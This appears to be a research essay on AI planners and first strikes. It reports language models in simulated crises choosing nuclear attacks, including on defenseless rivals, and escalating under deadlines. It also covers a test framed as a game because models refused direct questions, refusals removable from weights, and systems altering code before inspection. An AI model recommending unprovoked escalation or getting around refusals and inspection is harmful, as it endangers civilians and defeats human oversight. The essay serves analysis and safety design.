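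Other research suggests that people often trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. Participants identified something, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little more were prone to overtrust it, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most.

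Distrust alone would not lower the share of the planner's strikes that hit rivals that were not about to attack. If an overseer in the base-rate example vetoed two thirds of the recommended strikes at random, the planner would start about 197 wars instead of 590, but 84 percent of them would still be against such rivals. To lower that share, the overseer needs evidence that the warning system lacked or misread, and enough time to examine it.

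## Do people and language models strike first in controlled tests?

A government that attacks first may be afraid, ambitious or both, and historians can rarely tell how much each motive mattered. In a laboratory, researchers can remove one motive and see whether people still attack.

### Fear of a stranger

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) describes a game that isolates fear as a motive for attack. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a button on the screen. If neither presses the button within a minute, both keep their money. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, while the other player loses 1,000 yen and can no longer press. Pressing costs money, so a player who cares only about money has no reason to do it unless the other player might.

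Almost half of the players attacked. Some might have done so because they enjoyed finishing ahead, so the researchers also ran a version in which only one player in each pair had a working button. The players with working buttons had no attack to fear, and only 1 of the 26 attacked.

*The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis about these experiments, argues that the players had no reasonable expectation of an attack, but their fear was accurate. Assuming each player has an even chance of being faster when both attack, attacking pays better than waiting whenever the risk of attack is above 18 percent. With half of the players attacking, attackers would average 1,175 yen and those who waited 1,000. Everyone would have earned more if nobody had attacked. The game between two planners has the same structure, with mutual waiting and mutual attack both stable.

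*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) repeated the game with smaller stakes. The amounts in the table are what each player keeps, in yen.

| Experiment | Peace | Striking first | Being struck first | Risk above which striking pays | Share that attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,500 | 1,400 | 500 | 18% | Almost half |
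| 2016 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 40% | About 40% |
| 2017 | 1,000 | 900 | 500 | 33% | 19% |

In 2017 the attackers were too fearful, since they could expect about 861 yen, compared with 904 for players who waited. In 2016 attacking and waiting paid about the same.

The strike threshold doesn't predict these rates well. It was highest in 2016, yet twice as many players attacked then as in 2017. One possible reason is that a victim lost 80 percent of the money in 2016 but only half in 2017, and people may respond more to the size of the possible loss than they would if they followed the formula. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as how long players had to think, which was five minutes in 2016.

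Players attacked even without a particular reason to distrust their opponent. The 2017 experiment divided 176 students into two groups according to whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The students attacked members of their own group exactly as often as members of the other group. Men attacked more often than women (30 percent compared with 5 percent).

Mifune and colleagues also let groups of three decide together. They expected people to fear a group more than an individual, but players who faced a group attacked about as often as those who faced one person. Groups facing a lone player attacked most often, at roughly twice the rate of the others. The researchers suggest that these groups may have expected the lone player to panic and attack them. That would be the fear of being feared that Schelling described, though mistaken in this case. Another possibility is that a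 group had more to lose, since a successful attack took 400 yen from each member.

These games are over in seconds, but the game in Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014) lasts many rounds, during which both players build up earnings. In any round, a player can "deactivate" the other, who then loses all past earnings, earns much less from then on and can't strike back. By comparing four versions of the game, Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it. Mutual trust could reduce the hostility considerably.

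In both kinds of game, people attacked because they feared a motive that hardly anyone had. In the 2013 game, about 4 percent attacked when they were safe from attack, and almost half attacked when they weren't. This resembles the contagion in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where a few unconditional aggressors can make everyone attack. But the players probably didn't work through a long chain of reasoning about each other's thresholds, and being a little nervous about a stranger would have been enough to make them attack.

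### A rival that is growing stronger

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) tested something very close to the two-period model of preventive war. The players were students in Nanjing.

In each period, the rising player offers the declining player a share of a 10-token prize. A fight costs each side 5 tokens, and the winner takes all 20. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first period and 30 percent in the second. Only the declining player can start a fight, so it has no reason to fear being attacked.

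Fighting at once is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. The rising player can offer at most 10 in the first period and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so the theory predicts that the declining player will always fight. Unlike in the earlier model, the cost of war affects this prediction, because a fight in the second period also puts the tokens from the first at stake. In the experiment, declining players fought at once 57 percent of the time. In another version, where their chance of winning was 70 percent and the theory predicted peace, they still fought 41 percent of the time.

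The pattern is clearer among declining players who had received the best possible offer, all 10 tokens. The researchers also varied the cost of war, which gives four cases:

| Chance of winning now | Cost of war to each side | Average value of fighting now | Share that fought after an offer of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 7 | 8% |
| 70% | 5 | 9 | 25% |
| 80% | 5 | 11 | 47% |
| 80% | 1 | 15 | 65% |

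An expected-value planner would never fight in the top two rows and always fight in the bottom two. The students also fought more often as war became a better bet, but the change was gradual. Replacing them with such a planner would have prevented every war where fighting was a bad bet and started many more where it was a good one. Some of the students' restraint may have been ordinary caution, because a fight worth 11 tokens on average carried a one in five chance of losing 5.

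The declining players were right to worry about the second period, because rising players who reached it offered less than half a token on average. Rising players could announce a second offer in advance, but declining players ignored these announcements, as the theory predicts.

When the computer forced rising players to keep their promises, the rate of immediate war fell from 57 to 44 percent. It might have fallen further, but 42 percent of the time rising players promised less than the 11 tokens a fight was worth. War still followed about a third of the promises of 11 tokens or more.

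Talking reduced fighting more than binding promises did, which the theory doesn't predict. When players could exchange messages for two minutes before each round, they fought immediately only 29 percent of the time. Some pairs agreed to split the tokens equally in both periods. An opening offer of 5 led to a fight 66 percent of the time without messages, but only 31 percent with them. Playing all 20 rounds against the same partner also lowered the rate of immediate fighting, to 37 percent.

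Two experiments are consistent with the finding that patient states are the ones that fight, though that last result might seem to conflict with it. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested the finding with a game in which players repeatedly divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes. According to Abbink and colleagues, preventive wars became more common when the future counted for more. *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) likewise found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important.

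The two games probably differ in what a longer future puts at stake. In Tingley's game, a player who loses strength may have to live with worse terms for a long time. In the Nanjing game, the declining player regains full strength at the start of every round, so meeting the same partner again lets both players build a reputation without making decline more harmful. Real declining states usually don't regain their strength at regular intervals, so Tingley's game is the closer match.

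### Nuclear crises between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities.

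The player who picks the more severe action gains territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead wins the game. If both choose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction. This scoring is zero-sum, which makes war look better than it is. A model optimizing only to win would have good reason to choose an action slightly more severe than its rival's.

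The closest match to preemption is a scenario called First Strike Fear. Its briefing says that the rival is preparing a massive nuclear strike and may launch within hours. It also says that whoever strikes first will probably survive and dominate, while waiting means "certain destruction". A planner that took this literally would strike under any of the decision rules above. A launch therefore shows that a model accepted the briefing, but little about how it would respond to an uncertain threat.

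In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on turn 4. Its stated reasons were that "the window for preemptive action is closing" and that GPT-5.2's repeated warnings were cover for final preparations. According to Payne's main text, this was the only time in the 21 games that a model deliberately chose that option. By Gemini's own account, however, GPT-5.2 had already been using nuclear weapons on a smaller scale, so Gemini's attack was not the first nuclear attack of the game.

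Claude responded to the same scenario very differently in a game against Gemini. On the first turn it chose to return its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that acting on flawed intelligence could trigger the nuclear exchange it was trying to prevent. On turn 4 it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive measures for preparations to strike first, called this a "classic security dilemma spiral," and de-escalated.

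Claude had grounds for its doubts. In the scenario, intelligence agencies have "high confidence" in their warning, but a separate profile of the rival describes the intelligence as moderate, "with significant gaps". The rules also justified the doubts, because they included no scheduled attack and gave the win to the side with more territory if the game reached the deadline. The briefing gave each leader a reason to fear the other before either had done anything.

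Claude showed restraint at first, but after Gemini also de-escalated, Claude gradually increased the pressure until it won. Payne concludes that Claude's early caution was a strategy rather than a fixed limit. The game still shows that a model can question an alarming briefing, even when told that hesitation is fatal.

### Windows and deadlines

Payne's Power Transition scenarios set a rising challenger against a declining leading power, with no deadline. Payne reports that every game contained reasoning about acting before the balance shifted or the opportunity disappeared. In one, Claude led the declining side and gave the standard motive for preventive war, writing that it had "limited time before my position deteriorates further".

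But Claude used the same argument when it led the rising side. According to the theory, a rising power should wait, because it can get better terms later. The scenario text encourages the opposite with the line "this is your moment to challenge the established order". Claude also twice said it had been told that "this opportunity may not come again". That phrase isn't in the scenario texts that Payne prints, so it may come from another part of the prompt. If so, some of Claude's reasoning about a closing window just repeated the prompt.

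Under the rules that Payne describes, neither side's forces grow during a game, and they shrink only in combat. The shift in power existed only in the story, so a model that ignored the story and studied the rules would have had no preventive reason to hurry.

Window reasoning didn't always lead to extreme action. GPT-5.2's most severe actions in its three Power Transition games ranged from moving tactical nuclear weapons forward to a single limited nuclear strike, and it lost all three games.

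GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Payne assigns each action a number, hidden from the models, with 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak was 175 in games without a deadline, equivalent to moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline it was 900, between threatening the rival's cities and giving a final warning. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with deadlines.

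In one of those games, a contest over minerals, the side that held more territory after turn 15 would win everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", carried out a limited nuclear strike and won. Theory predicts such a strike when a deadline removes the value of waiting.

The figure of 900 includes two games in which GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, and Payne's account of them is inconsistent. According to several footnotes, GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. According to the main text, it chose a final warning in one game and several tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and a random accident rule raised both choices to the maximum. The main text is more convincing because the rule can raise an action by one to three steps, which fits both cases, and because GPT-5.2 described its planned strikes as "strictly limited to military targets".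 If the median were calculated from the actions GPT-5.2 chose, it would be roughly 790 instead of 900, which is still far above 175.

It is less certain that the deadline caused the increase. Payne used deadlines only in certain scenarios, which were also more frightening. They include First Strike Fear and a scenario in which defeat means the destruction of the regime and the models are told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. The best evidence that the deadline mattered comes from early rounds of First Strike Fear in which the simulation did not enforce it. GPT-5.2 de-escalated in those rounds, even though it had been told that survival required a preemptive strike.

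Payne also reports that the side labelled the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, and calls this a modest first-mover advantage. The result is weak evidence that striking first helps a side win. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 18 throws about 41 percent of the time. Both sides also chose simultaneously, so the aggressor didn't actually move first. And the aggressor was always the same fictional country, with a larger nuclear arsenal and a smaller army than its rival.

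### An invasion and a defenseless rival

Changing one detail of a scenario at a time is a more systematic way to find out what affects a model's decisions. Chupilkin (2025) did this in *The Prompt War* with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. One of the five scenarios resembles the decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Intelligence services warn that a country under sanctions may be rebuilding weapons of mass destruction, and the model must say on a scale from 0 to 100 whether it would order an invasion within a month. This war would be preventive because no attack is imminent, although Chupilkin calls it preemptive.

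The scenario varies seven details, each with two possible values, and the model answered each of the 128 combinations 100 times. Its score for this invasion averaged 33 and was above 50 in 18 percent of cases. A high chance of victory and strong public support at home each raised the score by about 24 points. Military deaths, civilian deaths and other costs generally lowered it by 5 to 10 points each.

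A closing window of opportunity had a statistically significant effect in this scenario and one other, but not in the remaining three. This result is much weaker than Payne's finding of window reasoning in every Power Transition game, but the two don't necessarily conflict. The changing balance of power is the main subject of Payne's scenarios, while in Chupilkin's the window is one line in a list of seven. A window can also appear in a model's reasoning without much effect on its decision.

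None of the seven details describes the threat itself, so the scenario never varies how likely the country is to have the weapons or how soon it might use them. The experiment can therefore show that GPT-4o mini is more willing to invade when success is likely, but not whether it has anything like a strike threshold.

Chupilkin repeated the test on other models, and their average scores across the five scenarios ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both gave the closing window more weight than GPT-4o mini did, though all the models tested are now old.

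*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine newer models on an attack that carries no risk. Two countries compete for a mineral, and only one of them has nuclear weapons. After nine rounds of rising tension, the model advises the nuclear-armed country on its final move. A nuclear launch destroys the rival and wins the game at once. According to the prompt, there is no retaliation and the country's leaders expect to win. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

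The table shows how often each model launched when the prompt was in English, with 30 runs for each situation.

| Model | Losing badly | Level | Winning easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% | 88% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 83% | 100% |
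| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, the country is winning easily and would win without launching, so even a little concern for the people on the other side should make waiting the better choice. Five of the nine models still launched at least 79 percent of the time. Fear of a nuclear attack can't explain this, since the rival had no nuclear weapons. Sonnet's explanation for one launch was that it removed all uncertainty and had no downside.

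An optimizing planner can't consider anything its objective leaves out, but a language model sometimes does. Touchent searched Sonnet's reasoning in the "winning easily" runs for moral words, none of which appeared in the prompt. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such words, compared with 11 of the other 17. The words may not have caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. Still, the result is some evidence that a language model can bring in values its prompt didn't mention, though not reliably.

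The language of the prompt made a large difference for Sonnet, which launched in 40 percent of the "winning easily" runs in English and in none of them in Japanese. With the English prompt, it launched in 93 percent of runs when told to do all its reasoning in English and in 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Four of the five models that launched most readily did so in almost every case, whatever the language.

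### How much the briefings explain

The most obvious criticism is that the researchers told the models to attack, or nearly did. First Strike Fear describes waiting as suicide. Touchent asks the model to win and makes a nuclear launch the surest way to do so. In Payne's games, the more severe action gains territory. A person who launched under these conditions might reasonably say they were playing the game as written.

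Payne discusses a related objection, that details borrowed from the early Cold War may have led the models to act out familiar history, and calls it a legitimate criticism. Payne answers that the same text produced very different behavior. That is a good answer about differences between models, because the First Strike Fear briefing can't explain why Gemini launched and Claude held back when both received it. But the briefing could easily have made both more aggressive, and the games contain no neutral version that would show by how much.

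How often a model strikes first depends on the test, as GPT-5.2's behavior in Payne's and Touchent's tests shows. In Payne's open-ended games it was so restrained that its rivals took advantage of it, and even under a deadline it apparently never chose all-out nuclear war. In Touchent's test it launched every time in English, even when it was already winning. Unlike in Payne's games, the decision in Touchent's test comes in the final round, the rival can't retaliate, and the prompt presents the scenario as an academic game. Any of these differences might explain the change.

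Touchent chose the game format because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The test therefore leaves out refusal, one of the ways a model might hold back. This makes the results less informative about how a chatbot would respond to a user who asks for a nuclear attack, but perhaps not about military planning. A planning tool would also receive its task in technical language, as a comparison of courses of action, and might never get a question that prompted it to refuse.

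The dependence on wording is itself important, because real briefings can be alarming and wrong, as American intelligence on Iraq was in 2002. A planner that strikes whenever it is told that delay is fatal is dangerous even if it is not otherwise inclined to attack. Payne's test can't show how a model would respond to a more typical briefing, in which the evidence is mixed and analysts disagree.

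Another weakness is the small number of games. Payne acknowledges that 21 are too few for firm statistical conclusions on every point, and the contrast between Gemini and Claude in First Strike Fear comes from single games. Touchent's 30 runs per situation give much firmer rates, but only for one very artificial decision. Payne expected newer versions to replace the models soon, and they have. Touchent tested newer Claude and Gemini models than Payne did, and they ranged from never launching to always launching, so newer models were not uniformly more restrained.

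### Comparing models with people

Payne cites a 2024 study that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and describes the models as significantly more aggressive. Touchent quotes the same study more cautiously, as finding that models "can be more aggressive". Both descriptions concern aggressiveness in general, so they don't establish whether a model is more likely to strike first than the person it advises.

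The survey experiment on false AI warnings put people and models in the same crisis. Without a warning, a few people launched and neither model did, but this doesn't show that the models were more cautious. A model that launched as often as the people did would still have about a 40 percent chance of not launching in ten runs.

Touchent's results are hard to compare with those from the version of the button game in which only one player could attack. Only 1 person in 26 attacked a defenseless stranger, while several models almost always destroyed a defenseless country. But the people had to pay to attack and would have taken real money from someone in another room. The models secured a victory by attacking fictional victims, as many people would probably do in a board game they were playing to win.

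A fair comparison would give people and models the same game with the same payoffs. The button game would suit this well because it is short to describe and researchers already know how people play it. If a model attacked often when its opponent had a button and rarely when it didn't, its behavior would resemble that of people who attack out of fear. Fear could not explain the attacks if they were equally common in both versions. The Nanjing game could show whether a model switches abruptly from peace to war when fighting becomes worth more than 10 tokens, as an expected-value planner would, or changes gradually, as the students did. Researchers would have to change the story and the numbers, since a model's training data may include descriptions of these experiments.

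## What would make waiting the better choice?

An expected-value planner waits as long as it estimates that the probability of an attack is below its strike threshold. A government that wants its planner to wait can therefore raise the threshold or give the planner good reason to lower its estimate.

### Changing the values of war and peace

In the running example, peace is worth 80, striking first 50, and being struck first 20. Changing any of these values moves the threshold.

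| Change | New value | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.5 |
| The rival's forces can survive a strike and retaliate | Striking first falls to 30 | 0.83 |
| The planner's own forces can survive a strike | Being struck first rises to 45 | 0.86 |
| The rival offers a better settlement | Peace rises to 100 | 0.63 |

Whether a rival could still retaliate after a first strike depends mostly on the rival. A government can help by not building weapons that could destroy the rival's means of retaliating, though few governments want to make an enemy's missiles safer. Protecting its own forces is easier to justify, and it also raises the rival's threshold for striking first.

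Protecting the planner's own forces does little against a preventive motive. If the planner expects peace to be worth only 45, it prefers a first strike worth 50 however well its forces would survive an attack. The adversary's secure retaliation still helps, because it lowers the value of striking first to 30. The planner then accepts the worse peace unless it puts the probability of an attack above 15/25, or 0.6.

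Neither remedy alone would make a worst-case planner wait. It would compare 30 with 20 in the second row and 50 with 45 in the third, and strike both times.

Inspections instead change the planner's estimate of the risk. Suppose the planner puts the chance of attack at 60 percent, and inspectors would find any preparations four times out of five. If they find nothing, its estimate falls to 23 percent, well below the original threshold. Inspections work only if the inspectors can choose where to look.

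### Concessions and slower shifts in power

Few things shift the balance of power as much as a new alliance. Yet Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, surveyed wars from 1817 to 2007 and found little evidence that states launched preventive attacks to stop an alliance from forming. Part of their explanation is that the allies buy off the state the alliance is aimed at.

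In their model, forming an alliance takes time, and in each period the allies succeed with probability $r$. Until they do, the target can start a war that blocks the alliance, and the allies can offer the target a larger share of whatever is in dispute. An offer that the target will accept exists if

$$r\le\frac{(1-\delta)(1-w)}{\delta\,(w-w')}$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are what war is worth to the target before and after the alliance takes effect, and $\delta$ is, as before, the weight it gives the next period. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8.

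| Chance per period that the alliance takes effect | Share the target needs in the meantime | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0% |
| 70% | 1.06 | 30% |
| 95% | 1.26 | 5% |

In the last two rows, even getting everything in dispute would not be enough for the target, so it attacks if the allies' first attempt fails. An alliance that forms very quickly is fairly safe because the allies will probably complete it before the target can act. But if the target learned of the plan in time to attack before the first attempt, war would be certain in both rows.

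Allies often do better by limiting or delaying an alliance than by risking war. Benson and Smith think this happened in 1990, when about 400,000 Soviet troops were still in East Germany. West Germany gave the Soviet Union large loans and agreed to limit the united country's forces to 370,000. The agreement also restricted NATO troops in the east and gave the Soviet army time to withdraw. Mikhail Gorbachev had opposed a united Germany in NATO, but he accepted it.

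In April 2008, by contrast, NATO confirmed that Georgia would eventually join and promised to return to the question in December. Russia invaded in August. Benson and Smith interpret the war as an attempt to block Georgia's membership. Much of their evidence comes from statements by Russian leaders, who had reason to blame NATO. The invasion also came after Georgia sent troops into South Ossetia to try to end separatist attacks.

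A concession avoids part of the commitment problem if the target receives it before the balance shifts, but it can't protect the target from later shifts. In 1999 NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic despite Russian opposition.

### Can a state with a decisive lead promise restraint?

Concessions may not be enough if a rival fears for its survival. A state whose AI might put other countries at its mercy would have to promise not to use that power against them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable and describe four kinds of cost a government could use to back it up.

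| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example | Can it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge | Yes, if the cost is large enough |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI follow rules | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing that spending for years | No |
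| Reducible cost | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the cost is large enough |

Sunk and installment costs don't show that a government is restrained, because an aggressive one would accept them too. The aggressive government has even more reason to avoid a preventive war, since it expects to gain so much from its lead afterwards. Once it has the lead, it must bear those costs whatever it does, so they no longer affect its choice.

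The other two can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain an aggressive government would expect from dominating its rivals. Damage to its reputation probably isn't a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the voters benefited, and other countries might be unable to punish a state so much stronger than they were.

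A deposit is more promising because it doesn't depend on anyone's disapproval. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep in large numbers in a country it had little control over and use remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It is hard to say how many chips would be enough, because AI might make the United States much richer. An aggressive government might also try to recover the chips by force, although it would have to attack its rival and the host at the same time.

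Even a large penalty might not reassure a rival that expects American intentions to change. If a restrained government might turn aggressive with probability $p$, the rival holds back only if

$$p\le\frac{c}{V_B}$$

where $c$ is what a preventive war would cost the rival and $V_B$ is what domination would cost it. This is the strike threshold again, with domination in place of being struck first. If war would cost the rival 30 and domination 300, the rival will tolerate a risk of up to 10 percent.

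That is a demanding standard, but a rival's doubts about AI make it easier to meet. Suppose the rival sees an even chance that AI can give any country such an advantage, an even chance that the United States would get it, and an even chance that the United States would then abuse it. The combined risk is 12.5 percent, so the rival attacks. If American promises cut the chance of abuse from 50 to 35 percent, the combined risk falls below 9 percent and the rival waits. But if the rival were sure that the United States would gain the advantage, the same promises would leave a risk of 35 percent. Patell and Guest likewise think restraint is much more practical when rivals are uncertain.

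Measures the United States could take soon include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI models should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programs. Patell and Guest expect each measure to be inadequate alone, but think several together might be enough. New rules for AI weapons could backfire by suggesting that such weapons were coming. A reputation for restraint would make these measures more credible, but five days after the paper's date, the United States and Israel attacked Iran during negotiations.

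The most convincing promise would be one the United States could not break. One proposal is to build AI systems that refuse to help dominate another country. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone with access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) can cheaply remove the refusals. Rivals would also need to know that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Even a system that always refused might do research that others turned into weapons, or help build a successor that did not refuse.

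Another proposal is the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the American arsenal, or rivals would fear the rest. They would also have to detect attacks reliably, even though their owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might conceal a real one to keep them locked. A weapon that shuts down over another country's territory would be harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location.

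Patell and Guest also consider a mechanism that would punish a first strike automatically, for example by cutting off power to the attacker's own military data centers. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty is harder for leaders to cancel, but a false alarm or a faked signal could disable a country that had attacked nobody.

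### Could machines make promises that people cannot?

Software might be able to prove what it will do by opening itself to inspection, which a government can't do. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that advanced AI systems could let rivals inspect copies of them, or could build a successor system whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

Such promises would be most useful if they were conditional. In the earlier case, each of two planners prefers striking first, worth 85, to peace, worth 80. If one binds itself to wait whatever happens, the other strikes and the one that waited gets 20. If each binds itself to wait only if the other has done the same, both get 80. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) likewise notes that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not.

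In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two computer programs could make this kind of agreement. Each program reads the other's code, cooperates if the two match, and otherwise defects. But Glass (2026) points out in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the agreement fails if someone rewrites one program, even without changing how it behaves. Programs that try to predict each other's behavior are more flexible but harder to write. In a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

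Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers scrambled the names in the code. Newer models would probably do better, but reading a short program is far easier than finding a hidden plan of attack in a military system.

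Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain language, which a language model applied to decide whether a player would share a prize with another player or take it all. Strategies that shared with cooperative players and took from exploitative ones did best. This approach tolerates differences in wording, but the model can misread a strategy. Also, if each of two players will share only if the other would, their strategies don't determine whether they both share or both take, since either outcome is consistent. Two planners face the same problem if each will wait only when the other would.

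Inspection is useful only if the inspected code is the code that will run. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a party might change its code after an inspection, or have code that nobody can inspect completely. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, adds that a system could secretly change something in the outside world before allowing an inspection. A much more powerful AI system could act as an arbitrator, but it would be expensive, and even it might not be able to understand large neural networks.

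Inspection can also reveal too much. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could avoid a war by proving that its army is strong. But inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and its rival would launch a sneak attack only if it knew which one. The strong country therefore refuses inspection, and a rival that thinks the country is probably weak demands too much, which leads to war.

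DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure, in which each system reveals its secrets only to a system that has already committed not to exploit them, could solve this problem. They acknowledge that current systems can't do this. Clifton warns that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can make such agreements. A system that took the time to build a more transparent successor might also fall dangerously far behind its competitors.

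Better commitments make threats more credible too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that they could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and prevent anyone from backing down in a crisis. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) finds an advantage in making an irrevocable commitment first, because the other side then has to respond to it. Governments that avoid a race to strike first might therefore race to commit first instead. If both commit to incompatible demands, they will fight. Clifton suggests they could reduce this risk by also committing to a procedure for settling such clashes.

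### Designing a planner that waits

Most of these remedies need a rival's cooperation, but a government can change its own planner at any time, for example by giving it a longer horizon. If any war causes a further 20 points of losses in later years, whoever starts it, counting those losses raises the threshold from 0.5 to 50/80, or about 0.63. But a longer horizon also gives more weight to the rival's future strength, and the rival could use the delay to arm. Regular reviews would let the planner respond if the rival was only stalling.

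Counting the rival's losses has a larger effect. Suppose the rival has the same values as the planner, so it loses 60 in a surprise attack. Striking a harmless rival then causes a total loss of 90 instead of 30, while striking a rival that is about to attack still saves the planner 30. The threshold rises to 90/120, or 0.75. In the false-alarm example, a closing window had lowered the threshold to 0.14. Counting a harmless rival's losses raises it to 65/95, or 0.68, so the planner no longer strikes after a single alarm.

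An aggressor could exploit a planner that cared about its enemies as much as its own side. If the planner gave equal weight to the losses of a rival about to attack, its threshold in the original example would be 1, and it would never have reason to strike first. The planner can avoid this by giving less weight to an attacker's losses, though an attacking country also has civilians who had no part in the decision to attack. Designers should also check for the opposite problem. Clifton warns that training an AI system to outperform its opponents could make it spiteful, so that harm to an enemy would partly make up for the system's own losses.

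A stricter approach is to remove unprovoked strikes from the planner's options, though a rival could then prepare its attack without fear of being struck first. The planner loses nothing from this ban when the risk of attack is below the strike threshold, because it would wait anyway. At a risk of 80 percent, striking is worth 50 points and waiting only 32, so the planner loses 18 points. If its forces can survive an attack, so that being struck first is worth 45, waiting is worth 52 and the planner again loses nothing. A government that wants to give up first strikes should therefore begin by making sure its forces can survive an attack.

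Leaders might drop the ban just when it starts to matter, much as GPT-5.2's restraint gave way in games with deadlines. Existing locks on nuclear weapons stop individual officers from firing them without authorization, but they don't restrain the government. A ban that leaders could lift only through a slow, public process would give others time to object. But the process would also warn the rival, which might then strike first.

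The planner could also require stronger evidence before taking a step it can't reverse. In the month-long crisis described earlier, errors in the daily estimates gave the planner about an even chance of striking when the real risk was only 10 percent. Raising the estimate it needs to strike from 50 to 70 percent would cut that chance to about 4 percent. But the planner would also miss more real attacks. If the risk were really 90 percent, its estimate would be too low to trigger a strike on 16 percent of days, compared with 2 percent under the old rule. A rival could make such misses more frequent by hiding its preparations.

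The planner can guard against an attack it fails to foresee without starting a war. Suppose it can disperse its forces. As before, dispersing is worth 45 if the rival attacks and 75 if the rival does not. It is the best choice whenever the risk of attack is between 17 and 83 percent. Dispersing might alarm the rival, but the planner can reverse it.

Human authorization is the most familiar safeguard, but approval can become a formality if people come to trust a system that has always been right, as in the experiment on false warnings. The people who approve a strike should practice with a system that sometimes fails, and they should see the evidence before the system's recommendation. There is little time for review when missiles may be minutes away, but a preventive attack should always be reviewed, since no attack by the rival is imminent.

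Authorization also has to come from someone other than the leader who wants the war. In the United States that could be Congress, but presidents have often used force without its approval. Patell and Guest note that a 2014 reform bill would have covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A quick first strike with autonomous weapons might fall outside that definition. A rule meant to restrain such a planner would have to require approval for the decision to attack, regardless of how long the operation lasted or how many soldiers took part.
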